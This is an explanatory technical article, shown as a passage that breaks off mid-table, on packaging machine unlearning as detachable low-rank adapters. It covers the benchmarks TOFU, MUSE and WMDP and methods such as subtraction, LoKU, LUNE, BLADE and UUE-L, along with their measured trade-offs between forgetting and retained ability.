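# Machine unlearning packaged as detachable low-rank adapters

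## What a forgetting adapter is and why anyone would ship one

Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data. One way to do this is with a forgetting adapter, a small add-on file that suppresses the chosen knowledge when attached to the model and leaves the model's own weights (the numbers set by training) unchanged. The file is usually a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, a format engineers already used for fine-tuning models with limited computing resources.

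The case for shipping a forgetting adapter is clearest for open-weight models. Suppose a company releases a language model for anyone to download, and some months later has to delete one person's private details or a copyrighted book from it. By then other people have trained the weights further, and the company does not hold their copies. It could retrain its own model without the offending text, at great expense, but that would not change those copies. A forgetting adapter is a download of some tens of megabytes, and it fits, at least in shape, the models that others have built on the same base without changing its architecture. Their owners only have to attach it. A recurring difficulty with this approach is that they can also undo the forgetting by detaching the adapter, because the weights underneath have not changed.

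Developers of these adapters mostly give more modest reasons. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, point out that retraining all of a model's weights is expensive and hard to reverse or adapt from one application to another. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, value being able to switch the adapter off. Because the original model stays intact, a developer can roll back a bad edit, debug it, or start afresh when the next request arrives. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, suggested serving an unlearned model to everyday users and the unrestricted one to approved users such as virologists. With an adapter, a host could do both from one copy of the weights.

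### What forgetting is measured against

The strict definition of unlearning, set out in *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), compares the unlearned model with one that never saw the data. The training data D consists of a forget set F, which has to go, and a retain set R, on which behaviour should stay the same. The retrained reference is a model trained from scratch on R alone. Training is partly random, so two runs on R give two different models. Exact unlearning therefore requires the models produced by the unlearning procedure to have the same distribution as models trained on R. Approximate unlearning allows a gap between the two distributions, up to some tolerance, and the gap can be a distance between weights or between behaviours on some range of prompts.

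The reference rarely exists for models of commercial size. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, describe even partial retraining as prohibitively expensive at billions of parameters. Researchers instead fine-tune one copy of a small model on data they control and another on the same data without the forget set, then use the second copy as the reference.

Some unlearning requests come without a forget set. A publisher who wants a model to stop helping with weapons cannot list the documents responsible because, as *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes, facts and capabilities may derive from records that nobody has identified. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for requests with a definite forget set and call the others suppression, editing or alignment. The field has not adopted this distinction. Wang and colleagues, for example, test one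 adapter design both on invented biographies, where the forget set is known exactly, and on hazardous knowledge, where it is not.

### How a low-rank adapter works

Most of a language model consists of large matrices. A layer takes in a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a weight matrix W and passes on the result, y = Wx. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every entry of W. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze W and added a second path beside it:

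$$y = Wx + BAx$$

If W has d rows and k columns, then A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns. The number r is the rank, and it is small. A squeezes x down to r numbers, and B spreads those out again to the full width. The adapter can therefore shift the output only along r directions, the columns of B, and an input that A sends to zero passes through unaffected. Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B. The product BA is then zero, and the model with its new adapter behaves exactly as it did without one. From there training changes only A and B. (In practice a constant, α/r, also scales the second path. It can be folded into B.)

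Forgetting adapters are appealing because they are small. A 4096 by 4096 matrix, typical of a model with 7 billion parameters, has 16.8 million entries. A rank-16 adapter for it has 16 × 4096 entries in each of A and B, or 131,072 in total. Adapting two such matrices in each of 32 layers takes 8.4 million parameters, about 0.12% of the model. At 16 bits per parameter, the adapter takes up roughly 17 MB, compared with 13.5 GB for the full weights.

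Adapting more matrices makes the adapter larger. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues put rank-16 adapters on all seven projection matrices in each layer and report that about 0.2% of a 7-billion-parameter model is trainable. That looks low, because for Llama-2-7B, which they use, the share works out to nearer 0.6%. The adapter then has 40 million parameters and takes up 80 MB, which is still a small download. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the file for a customised model from 350 GB to 35 MB, and calculated that a hundred such models would need 354 GB of storage instead of 35 TB.

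Three operations matter for what follows, and they differ in what they do to W:

- Attaching an adapter means running both paths. The stored W does not change by a single bit.
- Merging means computing W + BA once and saving the sum in place of W. The merged matrix has the same shape as the old one and runs at the same speed, and no separate adapter remains.
- Detaching means dropping the second path, which leaves y = Wx, the original model.

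A merge is also reversible. Hu and colleagues note that anyone who has BA can subtract it to recover W, up to rounding error. They present this as a convenient way to switch quickly between tasks.

Wang and colleagues use another form of forgetting adapter. They insert a full square matrix U after the feed-forward part of selected layers, so that an output h becomes Uh. U starts as the identity matrix, so it initially leaves the output unchanged, and removing it restores the original computation. They also offer a low-rank version.

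### What an owner might attach it to

A descendant is any model that someone has made from the base by further training, merging or adding adapters. What the owner of one holds on disk depends on how they made it:

- A fully fine-tuned descendant has new weights throughout. Its owner holds W + Δ, where Δ can alter every entry. Attaching the forgetting adapter gives W + Δ + BA.
- A descendant with a separate task adapter consists of the untouched base and a second small file, B′A′, which the owner trained for their own purpose. *MAAT* (2026) works with models in this state, with a LoRA deliberately left unmerged. Attaching the forgetting adapter gives W + B′A′ + BA, with two adapters running side by side.
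- A descendant with a merged task adapter holds the sum W + B′A′ as one matrix. On disk it looks just like a fully fine-tuned model, although anyone who subtracts the public base weights will find a difference of low rank.

In all three cases the shapes match and the addition is valid, but the forgetting may not work. The publisher trained A and B on the base model's activations, and a descendant's earlier layers may feed different activations into A. Testing is needed to find out whether the effect survives.

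### Removal and suppression

Removal takes information out of the weights, while suppression leaves it there but keeps it out of the outputs. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that neither guarantees the other. Blocking an output leaves the data's influence in the weights, and a model retrained without a certain phone number might still produce it, because it has learned from other examples what phone numbers look like.

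An attached adapter suppresses what the model learned from the forget set without erasing it. Training on that set helped shape W, and W remains unaltered in the file next to BA, so it still encodes what it did before. Lizzo and Heck say the same of auxiliary modules in general, which they call efficient and reversible but which leave the underlying parameters intact. Yoon and colleagues regard methods that leave the weights unchanged as external filters. Their examples include prompt filters and decoding rules. They don't discuss detachable adapters under that heading, but their reasoning also applies to them.

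Merging is a harder case because the file no longer contains the original W. The merged weights will almost never equal those of a model retrained without the data, because leaving data out of training would normally shift a weight matrix in thousands of independent directions, while a rank-16 update can shift it in only sixteen. A merged adapter can therefore at best match the retrained model's behaviour, and whether the information is really gone depends on what someone can still extract from the merged model.

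Even methods that do rewrite weights often seem to suppress information rather than delete it, though the cleanest test concerns image classifiers. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tested 12 unlearning methods by using sparse autoencoders (small networks that split a model's activity into separate features) to find internal features specific to the forgotten class, then amplifying those features while the model ran. With most of the methods, much of the forgotten information came back. It had survived in the middle layers, and only the final decision had changed. Language models may differ, but there is no obvious reason to expect a smaller, low-rank edit to do better. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, treats suppression as the pragmatic choice because true removal often requires modifying all of a model's parameters, which scales badly and can damage the model.

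### How the benchmarks keep score

Much of the evidence on forgetting adapters comes from three benchmarks, TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. Each measures both forgetting and retained ability, because a model that outputs only gibberish could score well on forgetting alone.

**TOFU** uses people who do not exist. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned models on all 4,000 pairs and then tried to make them forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Their reference is a model fine-tuned on the remaining authors only. For each question in the forget set they compute a truth ratio:

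$$R = \frac{\text{average probability of several wrong answers}}{\text{probability of a paraphrase of the right answer}}$$

with each probability adjusted for the answer's length. One question asks in which genre the invented Carmen Montenegro writes. The right answer is historical fiction, and a wrong one is romance. A model trained on her biography strongly favours the right answer, which makes R small. A model that has never met her name has less to go on, and R is higher.

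The benchmark's "forget quality" compares these ratios from the unlearned model with those from the reference. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and converts it into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Higher values are better, and above the customary threshold of 0.05 the test does not distinguish the unlearned model from one never trained on the authors. The p-value is not the probability that the data is gone. Maini and colleagues got 0.90 when they compared two models trained on the same data, and about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ when they compared the reference with a model that had unlearned nothing. None of the four simple unlearning methods they tried on the smallest forget set reached 0.05.

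The p-value also depends on the number of questions. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) approximates it as 2 exp(−nD²), where n is the number of forget-set questions and D is the largest gap. For a gap of 0.2, the formula gives 0.40 with 40 questions (2 authors), a comfortable pass, but 2 × 10⁻⁷ with 400 questions (20 authors). Forget quality is therefore not comparable across different splits. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) reports that the result also changes significantly between the original answers and the paraphrases.

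TOFU measures retained ability with "model utility", the harmonic mean of nine scores. The scores come from applying three measures to questions about the retained authors, real authors and general facts. The measures are the probability of the right answer, the truth ratio (flipped so that higher is better) and ROUGE, which scores the word overlap between a generated answer and the correct one. A single very low score lowers a harmonic mean much more than an ordinary average. For example, eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.81 and a harmonic mean of 0.31.

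Yoon and colleagues complain that later papers use TOFU's data but drop the comparison with the reference, and simply reward a model for failing to give the right answer. The adapter results in *BLADE* show how adapters scored this way can overshoot the reference. The composite score rises as the right answers in the forget set become less probable and overlap less with what the model writes. On the smallest split, the retrained reference, which never saw the forget set, scores 0.655, while the forgetting adapters score at least 0.800. Overshooting may suit a publisher who wants silence on a subject, but it is a different goal from matching the reference.

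**MUSE** (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It tests verbatim memorisation by giving the model the start of a passage and comparing its continuation with the true one, and knowledge memorisation by asking questions about the content. It scores both by ROUGE. Questions about the retain set measure retained ability. Another test measures how well an attacker can tell forgotten articles from articles the model never saw, based on how well the model predicts them. "Privacy leakage" is the percentage difference between the attacker's success rate on the unlearned model and on the retrained reference, so zero is ideal. A large negative value means too little forgetting, and a large positive one means the model predicts the forgotten text so badly that it stands out. The last two criteria are how well the scores hold up as forget sets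 grow and as unlearning requests follow one another.

On the news articles, Lee and colleagues obtained these scores. Gradient ascent is plain training in reverse, away from the forget set.

| Model | Verbatim, forget set | Knowledge, forget set | Privacy leakage | Knowledge, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained reference | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
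| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent plus retain-set training | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |

The reference model scores 33.1 on questions about articles it never read, because word overlap gives credit for a reasonable guess. Zero is therefore the wrong target, and gradient ascent reaches it by destroying the model. The last row shows why the knowledge score isn't enough on its own. Its score of 31.0 is close to the reference, but the model has lost half of the knowledge it should have kept, and the attacker can easily pick out the forgotten articles.

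**WMDP** has no retrained reference model. Its four-choice questions test knowledge that could help someone build biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The original paper counted 4,157 questions, and the current set, as described in *TULIP* (2026), has 3,668: 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The goal is to lower accuracy to 25%, the rate for blind guessing, while maintaining scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and MT-Bench, a test of conversation. Li and colleagues lowered the accuracy of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions, while its MMLU average fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. However, accuracy fell steeply on MMLU's virology and computer-security questions, the subjects closest to the target. WMDP also records only which of the four letters the model ranks highest, so a score near 25% doesn't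 show whether the model has lost the knowledge or still has it but no longer shows it.

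## Making the adapter

A publisher can make a forgetting adapter in three ways. Subtraction trains an ordinary adapter on the unwanted material and then reverses its sign. Direct training trains the adapter from the start with a loss that rewards forgetting. Compression unlearns by updating all of the model's weights and then approximates the change with two thin matrices. The resulting files have the same format, but they differ in how much they make the model forget and how much else they damage. On current evidence, direct training is the best default, although its results depend heavily on the loss.

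### Subtraction

Subtraction is the easiest method to try because it needs no special loss and no retain set. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) added and subtracted trained adapters in *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations*. If adding BA makes a model write toxic comments, subtracting BA should make it write fewer.

The obvious way to negate an adapter is to flip the sign of every number in the file. That changes nothing, because the two minus signs cancel:

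$$(-B)(-A) = BA$$

Zhang and colleagues therefore flip the sign of only one factor and store {A, −B}, whose product is −BA. They use a strength λ between 0 and 1, tuned on validation data, to control how much of this product to apply.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Large by training an adapter on highly toxic internet comments. The original model produced toxic text in 5.8% of 1,000 samples. Attaching the adapter raised the share to 34.3%, and negating it lowered the share to 0.1%. Negation raised perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary prose, only from 16.44 to 16.67. Negating the changes from full fine-tuning on toxic text left 2.0% of samples toxic, and they suspect that the smaller edit disturbs the model less. They also took a LLaMA model's existing instruction-following adapter, trained it further on toxic replies, and subtracted 0.4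 of the change. Toxic replies to toxic instructions fell from 20% to 6%, while GPT-4's helpfulness rating on ordinary instructions fell from 7.87 to 7.63.

These are good results, but toxicity is a style of writing, so they don't show that subtraction can remove a particular person's address or the text of a book.

An adapter trained on bad text also learns useful things, such as how to write a coherent paragraph, and subtracting it takes those away too. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, tried to subtract only the bad part. Their method, Ext-Sub, needs an "expert" adapter trained on ordinary instructions and an "anti-expert" trained on untruthful or toxic answers. It multiplies out BA for each and compares the two products row by row. For a row e of the expert and the matching row u of the anti-expert, the steps are:

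1. Scale e and u to length one and add them. The sum points midway between the two rows, and Ext-Sub treats this as the direction of their shared ability.
2. Remove from u the part that lies along that direction. The remainder counts as the deficiency.
3. Subtract λ times the remainder from e.

If e = (1, 0) and u = (0.6, 0.8), the part of u along the direction midway between them is (0.8, 0.4), leaving a remainder of (−0.2, 0.4). Plain subtraction gives e − u = (0.4, −0.8), which loses more than half of the expert's first entry. Ext-Sub subtracts only the remainder, giving (1.2, −0.4), which keeps that entry. Each new row is a linear combination of rows from the two adapters, so the result can still be stored as a LoRA adapter, with rank at most the sum of their ranks.

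Nothing guarantees that the midway direction holds grammar and the remainder holds falsehood, and the results are mixed. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, a LLaMA-7B expert trained on one instruction dataset gave truthful answers 31.3% of the time. Plain subtraction at its best setting raised this to 32.3%, and Ext-Sub to 34.6%. With a different instruction dataset, the three figures barely differed, at 25.0%, 24.8% and 25.5%. Ext-Sub's clearer advantage is that it didn't make the model repeat itself as λ grew, as plain subtraction did.

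Subtraction did badly in a later comparison that used more specific content. In *From Facts to Personas*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one adapter to play 15 fictional characters and a second on only two of them, Alvy Singer and Mater, then subtracted the second from the first at full strength. The table gives ROUGE-L scores against each character's reference replies. The starting point is a fine-tuned model that has unlearned nothing.

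| Model | Forgotten characters | Retained characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 22.0 | 22.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, after subtraction | 17.2 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 21.0 | 21.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after subtraction | 21.2 | 20.1 |

On Llama, subtraction hurt the retained characters as much as the forgotten ones, and on Qwen it hurt only the retained ones. The comparison is rough because the fine-tuned model used a mixture of three small adapters, while Zeng and colleagues subtracted from a single adapter and did not tune the subtraction strength. Still, training the three-adapter mixture directly did much better. With negative preference optimisation, a loss that treats the unwanted answers as rejected ones, overlap for the forgotten characters on Llama fell to 6.7 while the retained characters stayed at 23.3. Zeng and colleagues attribute subtraction's failure to the characters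 sharing one low-rank space, so that subtracting two disturbs the rest.

Subtraction has two further problems for a publisher. First, a base model that can already recite a text makes few errors on it, so an adapter trained on that text may learn little, and subtracting it would then remove little. Second, anyone who receives {A, −B} can reverse the sign of −B and obtain an adapter trained to produce the material the publisher wanted removed.

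### Training the adapter to forget

Direct training adjusts A and B to make the forget set less likely. The simplest loss, gradient ascent, is flawed because it pushes hardest on tokens the model has already forgotten. It lowers the true next token's score (the number the model converts into a probability) with a gradient of size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The gradient is only 0.01 when a memorised token has a probability of 99%, but grows to 0.99 once that probability has fallen to 1%. Because log p has no lower limit, the loss also has no minimum at which training would settle.

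Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, add that gradient ascent raises the scores of all the other tokens in the vocabulary at once, including the many that make no sense in context. A common remedy, gradient difference, applies gradient ascent while also training normally on the retain set. They found that with a LoRA, the model either failed to forget within 20 passes over the data or forgot but lost much of its general ability.

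Their method, LoKU, changes both the loss and the starting point. The loss is an inverted hinge:

$$L = 1 + p - q$$

where q is the probability of the most likely token other than the true one. Training therefore promotes the runner-up, which is usually a sensible word, in place of the memorised one. The loss always lies between 0 and 2. The force on the true token is p(1 − p + q), which fades as p approaches zero. With p at 1% and q at 60% it is 0.016, compared with 0.99 under gradient ascent.

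The new loss was stable but slow with LoRA's usual initialization, so Cha and colleagues initialize the adapter from weights that matter to the forget set. They estimate each weight's importance by its Fisher information, the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, and divide its importance on the forget set by its importance on the retain set. They sum these ratios along each row of W to give the row a score. They then take the initial factors, B\* and A\*, from a low-rank approximation of W that favours high-scoring rows. To keep the model's behaviour unchanged at the start, they subtract B\*A\* from the frozen matrix.

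Because of that last step, the trained adapter BA fits the altered matrix W − B\*A\*, which only the publisher has. The change relative to the released W is BA − B\*A\*. The publisher can store this change as an ordinary LoRA by concatenating the factors, but this doubles the rank and the file size.

Cha and colleagues tested the method by making GPT-Neo models forget 32 passages that attackers could extract word for word. They counted a set of passages as forgotten once the model reproduced it no better than text it had never seen. The table shows what each change contributes in the largest model, which has 2.7 billion parameters and was tested with rank-16 adapters. All the unlearning runs in the table also train on a retain set.

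| Method | Passes needed | Reasoning accuracy | Dialogue score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | 52.3 | 11.5 | 10.4 |
| LoRA, gradient difference | 14.0 | 45.9 | 6.7 | 61.1 |
| LoRA, gradient difference, Fisher start | 6.8 | 44.8 | 9.3 | 68.7 |
| LoRA, inverted hinge | 17.8 | 49.6 | 8.5 | 22.2 |
| LoRA, inverted hinge, Fisher start (LoKU) | 10.3 | 49.6 | 10.7 | 16.0 |
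| All weights, inverted hinge | 6.6 | 51.8 | 12.9 | 10.7 |

The better starting point speeds up training with either loss. This helps with the inverted hinge, but with gradient difference it mostly makes the model worse faster. The best result, in the last row, uses no adapter, so packaging the forgetting as a LoRA made the results worse in this experiment.

On TOFU, LoKU sometimes made the model forget too much. When it was used to remove 20 authors from Llama-2-7B with ranks of 8 or 16, forget quality peaked and then fell as training continued, because the model had moved past the retrained reference model. A publisher without such a reference would not know when to stop training.

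Another approach is to teach the model a different answer. *LUNE* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a LoRA on prompts paired with replies that contradict the original fact, such as "The capital of France is Lyon". A language model writes the replies, and a filter discards any that hedge or repeat the original fact. The standard fine-tuning loss raises the probability of the new answer, and the old answer becomes less likely because the probabilities must sum to one. (The paper describes the loss as lowering the probability of the undesired response, but the formula raises the probability of the replies it trains on.) The method doesn't need a retain set.

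The wording of these replies makes a large difference. On RWKU, a benchmark of real-world facts, outright contradictions stopped Mistral-7B from giving the original answer on 88.5% of prompts, compared with 78.0% for hedged statements and 65.3% for loosely related remarks. With the best replies, the model kept 93.7% of its general performance. But when Liu and colleagues reworded the prompts, the original answer still came back about one time in five.

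Their success measure counts a confident falsehood as a full success, since it checks only that the old answer is missing. That may be acceptable for a trivia question, but a person who asks for their employer's name to be deleted may not want the model to invent another. Some of the training replies are plain denials, such as "J.K. Rowling did not write Harry Potter". These contain the information they are supposed to remove, which makes them a poor choice for private data.

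BLADE, by Toufikuzzaman and colleagues, aims for uncertainty and stops when it gets there. For each token in the forget set it measures the entropy H of the model's prediction, which is highest when all tokens are equally likely. With a vocabulary of V tokens the maximum is log V, and the loss for one token is

$$\max(0,\ \tau \log V - H)$$

where τ is a fraction between 0 and 1. Once the entropy passes the threshold, the loss and its gradient are exactly zero. For a vocabulary of 32,000 and a τ of 0.5, that happens when the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among about 179 tokens.

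BLADE protects the retain set with a constraint instead of a fixed weight. Each round begins with a few quick training steps on retained data. The method then takes one slower forgetting step, with a penalty if the loss on a fresh retained batch exceeds a budget. Let r be the excess over the budget. The loss for the forgetting step is

$$L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda r + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\max(0, r)^2$$

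where ρ is a constant. After a violation λ rises in proportion to r. When the retain loss is within budget λ falls again, but much more slowly, so one violation makes the method cautious for a long time afterwards.

On the Harry Potter half of MUSE, BLADE's adapter removed verbatim recall entirely, while the retrained reference scored 0.145. The adapter scored 0.089 on questions about the forgotten material, compared with 0.303 for the reference, and 0.638 on retained knowledge, compared with 0.687. It therefore forgot much more than the reference and retained nearly as much. On the BBC news half, it forgot too little, scoring 0.545 on questions about forgotten articles compared with 0.324 for the reference. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between the forget and retain articles, which come from the same source and share nearly half of their combined vocabulary.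 They also report that the adapter is vulnerable to relearning, in which further training brings the knowledge back.

They then changed one part of the method at a time. Replacing the entropy loss with gradient ascent cut retained knowledge on the books from 0.658 to 0.060, even with the constraint on. Turning off the constraint cut it to 0.092. Removing the quick repair steps had little effect, leaving it at 0.631. So the method seems to need both a bounded loss and an adaptive constraint.

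Their results also conflict with those of Cha and colleagues on how much is lost by using a LoRA. Training all the weights with BLADE's loss cut retained knowledge to 0.306, and Toufikuzzaman and colleagues conclude that low rank protects the model. Liu and colleagues also found that their adapter beat full fine-tuning on both forgetting and general performance. The BLADE comparison was a single run that changed only whether an adapter was used, so the other settings may have suited an adapter better. Most likely, low rank limits the damage from an aggressive unlearning method, while a gentle method works better when it can change every weight.

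### UUE-L, step by step

The methods described so far let the adapter disturb retained knowledge and then train it to repair the damage. UUE-L, the low-rank method by Wang and colleagues, restricts the adapter to changes that should cause little damage. Its adapter replaces a feed-forward block's output h, a list of d numbers, with Uh. The matrix U starts as the identity, and training changes it by ΔU.

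Wang and colleagues first run retain-set text through the model and collect the block's output for every token as the columns of a matrix H_R. They want ΔU·H_R to be close to zero, so that the adapter barely changes these outputs. To find which changes meet this condition, they compute the eigenvectors of the d × d matrix H_R·H_Rᵀ. Each eigenvector is a direction in the space of outputs, and its eigenvalue is the total squared size of the retained outputs along it. A tiny eigenvalue means that the retained outputs have almost no component in that direction.

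They keep the eigenvectors with eigenvalues below a threshold γ, put them in the columns of a matrix W₂, and form the projection

$$N = W_2 W_2^{\top}$$

Multiplying an output by N strips away everything except its part in these little-used directions. The adapter then acts only on Nh. This limits the total disturbance to the retained outputs:

$$\lVert \Delta U N H_R \rVert \le \sqrt{\gamma}\,\lVert \Delta U N \rVert$$

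With their default γ of 0.01, the disturbance is at most a tenth of the size of the update.

If outputs have three numbers and retained text uses only the first two, N turns a forget-set output of (3, 2, 1) into (0, 0, 1), and the adapter can act on that 1. N turns an output of (3, 2, 0) into all zeros, so no adapter of this form can change it. Protecting retained text this way therefore prevents the adapter from removing knowledge that uses only the same directions. The protection also covers only the text sampled for the retain set. When Wang and colleagues cut the number of Wikipedia samples far enough, general performance began to fall.

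The next step decides where to move the forget-set outputs. Simply maximising their distance from where they are now would have no end point. Instead, for each forget-set token, UUE-L uses gradient descent to find a small addition to h that makes the model more confident of the original answer. The sum of h and this addition is a point a, which represents even stronger recall. The target for the adapter is −a, directly opposite. Nobody has to specify a replacement answer. With the forget-set outputs in the columns of H_F and the points a in the columns of A_F, the quantity to minimise is

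$$\lVert (U + \Delta U) H_F + A_F \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \Delta U \rVert^2$$

where the second term keeps the update small. The full method, UUE, solves this exactly for a dense d × d update. UUE-L restricts the update to the form

$$\Delta U = QPN$$

where Q has d rows and r columns, and P has r rows and d columns. N stays fixed. P starts with random values and Q with zeros, as in an ordinary LoRA, and training alternates between a gradient step on Q and one on P.

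N is a large matrix, but the adapter doesn't need to include it, because PN is as small as P. For Llama-2-7B, Wang and colleagues adapt layers 12 to 18 with a rank of 32. Storing Q and PN for those seven layers takes 1.8 million numbers, or 3.7 MB at 16 bits each, compared with 235 MB for the dense version. The saving is mainly in file size, because computing the dense solution takes only 5.5% of UUE's running time. Most of the rest goes to finding the projection and the targets, which UUE-L also needs.

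An adapter that sits after a block looks different from a LoRA, which runs beside a matrix, but in this case the two are equivalent. The last thing a feed-forward block does is multiply some internal list z by a matrix W, so h = Wz. With the adapter attached, the output is

$$(I + QPN)Wz = Wz + Q(PNW)z$$

This is a LoRA on W with B = Q and A = PNW. The rank is still r, so any software that loads LoRA files could load it, or the publisher could merge it into W. If the block also adds a constant, the constant needs a matching correction. The converted file is somewhat larger, at about 6.8 MB, because z is longer than h. Because A includes the base model's W, the converted adapter would behave slightly differently from the original on a descendant whose W has changed.

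On the smallest TOFU task, forgetting two invented authors, with Llama-2-7B, UUE-L was better at forgetting than gradient ascent and the other baselines.

| Model | ROUGE-L, forget set | ROUGE-L, retain set | Model utility | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.952 | 0.982 | 0.627 | 0.0005 |
| Retrained reference | 0.397 | 0.989 | 0.581 | 1.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.610 | 0.911 | 0.557 | 0.001 |
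| UUE | 0.456 | 0.911 | 0.614 | 0.03 |
| UUE-L | 0.449 | 0.922 | 0.615 | 0.02 |

UUE-L moves the model's written answers most of the way from the original's to the reference's. But its forget quality of 0.02 is below the customary threshold of 0.05, so the adapted model is still statistically distinguishable from the reference. The approximation given earlier for the test's p-value implies that the largest gap between the model's distribution of truth ratios and the reference's shrank only from about 0.46 to 0.34. The adapter changed the model's written answers much more than its underlying preference for right answers over wrong ones.

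With ten authors to forget, forget quality dropped to 6 × 10⁻⁸, mostly because there were more questions than in the smaller task. By the same approximation, the gap was 0.29, down from 0.43 before unlearning. ROUGE on the forget set was 0.503, further from the reference's 0.398 than in the smaller task.

Some of the low overlap comes from broken text. A smaller model with the dense UUE adapter answered a question about one forgotten author's birthplace with "I can't reliably the birthplace." Wang and colleagues acknowledge that several of the sample answers are incomplete or incoherent.

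UUE-L lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B on WMDP's hazardous-knowledge questions from 64.5% to 35.8% in biology and from 44.5% to 33.1% in cybersecurity, both still above the 25% target. But it also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 60.8% to 49.3%. Wang and colleagues call this a better trade-off than that of RMU, which Li and colleagues published with WMDP. RMU pushes the model's internal activations on hazardous text towards random vectors. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, it lowered accuracy to 40.9% on biology and 42.4% on MMLU.

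That is far worse than RMU's original results on the same model, where biology accuracy fell to 29.3% and MMLU dropped by only 1.5 points. Wang and colleagues say their MMLU score concentrates on subjects close to biology and computer security, which may explain part of the difference in MMLU but not the difference in biology. Their run of RMU was probably weak, so UUE-L's advantage over it is little evidence that UUE-L is the better method. The dense UUE did less harm on a larger model, Yi-34B, where MMLU fell only from 72.6% to 71.0%, but biology accuracy was still 45.2%.

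### Compressing a full unlearning run

If unlearning works better with every weight available, as Cha and colleagues found, a publisher could do that first and make the adapter afterwards. Suppose full unlearning turns W into W′. The difference Δ = W′ − W has the right shape for an adapter, but it is a full matrix. PHLoRA, a method for extracting adapters from fully fine-tuned models, reduces it with a singular value decomposition:

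$$\Delta = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \dots$$

Each term responds to one input direction v and moves the output in one direction u, with strength σ. The terms are ordered from strongest to weakest, so keeping the first r gives the closest matrix of rank r. Splitting each σ between its u and v gives B and A.

Extracting the adapter this way works with any unlearning method, including those that nobody has adapted to LoRA. The extraction needs only the weights from before and after unlearning, so the forget set can already have been deleted, and the publisher can try several ranks without training again. The most demanding step is the full unlearning run, which needs much more memory than training an adapter does.

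Compression can discard the part of the edit that affects a particular prompt, even when it keeps most of the change. Suppose Δ has just four singular values: 6, 3, 2 and 1. Their squares sum to 50, and the first two account for 45, so a rank-2 adapter keeps 90% of the change by the usual measure. Now suppose a prompt about a forgotten person produces an input of length one along v₃. The full edit moves the layer's output by 2, but the compressed adapter does not move it at all, so for that prompt the layer behaves as it did before unlearning.

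The decomposition ranks changes by size, but the largest changes are not necessarily the most important for forgetting. It may keep a large term that is only a side effect and discard a small one that suppresses a particular phone number or repairs a retained ability. A publisher therefore has to repeat both the forgetting and the retention tests on the compressed adapter, even if the full edit scored well. Weighting the approximation towards inputs from the forget set might help, much as LoKU weights its starting point, but the forget set would then have to be available at this stage too.

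PHLoRA was designed for ordinary fine-tuning, where the important changes often fit in a few directions. Edits that erase many unrelated facts may spread across more directions. Until someone measures this, compression is best used as a fallback for unlearning methods that fail when trained as an adapter.

### Choosing the rank, matrices and layers

The most direct evidence on rank comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained LUNE adapters with ranks of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 on four datasets. Forgetting and general performance both improved up to a rank of about 16 and then levelled off, while ranks of 2 and 4 were noticeably worse. Sixteen is a reasonable starting point, and it is also the rank used in BLADE and in LoKU's main comparison. However, the sweep measured whether the old answer disappeared, not whether the model matched a retrained one. A higher rank also can't make up for a bad loss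 function. Cha and colleagues found that gradient difference sometimes failed to forget even at rank 32.

The choice of matrices seems to matter more. The original LoRA paper recommended adapting the query and value matrices in the attention layers, which determine what each token draws from the others. Cha and colleagues found that adapting only these matrices did not make the smallest GPT-Neo forget within 20 passes, even at a rank of 32. Adapting the feed-forward matrices succeeded much more often, which fits earlier research that located much of a model's factual knowledge in the feed-forward blocks. LUNE and BLADE adapt both attention and feed-forward matrices, while UUE-L adapts only the feed-forward output. A publisher who keeps the usual fine-tuning defaults could therefore adapt the wrong matrices.

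Wang and colleagues compared three groups of six layers, using the dense UUE on Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion parameters) and the two-author TOFU task. In this setup, the retrained reference scores 0.438 on the forget set.

| Layers adapted | ROUGE-L, forget set | ROUGE-L, retain set | Model utility | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (1–6) | 0.392 | 0.672 | 0.458 | 0.029 |
| Middle (10–15) | 0.318 | 0.923 | 0.520 | 0.054 |
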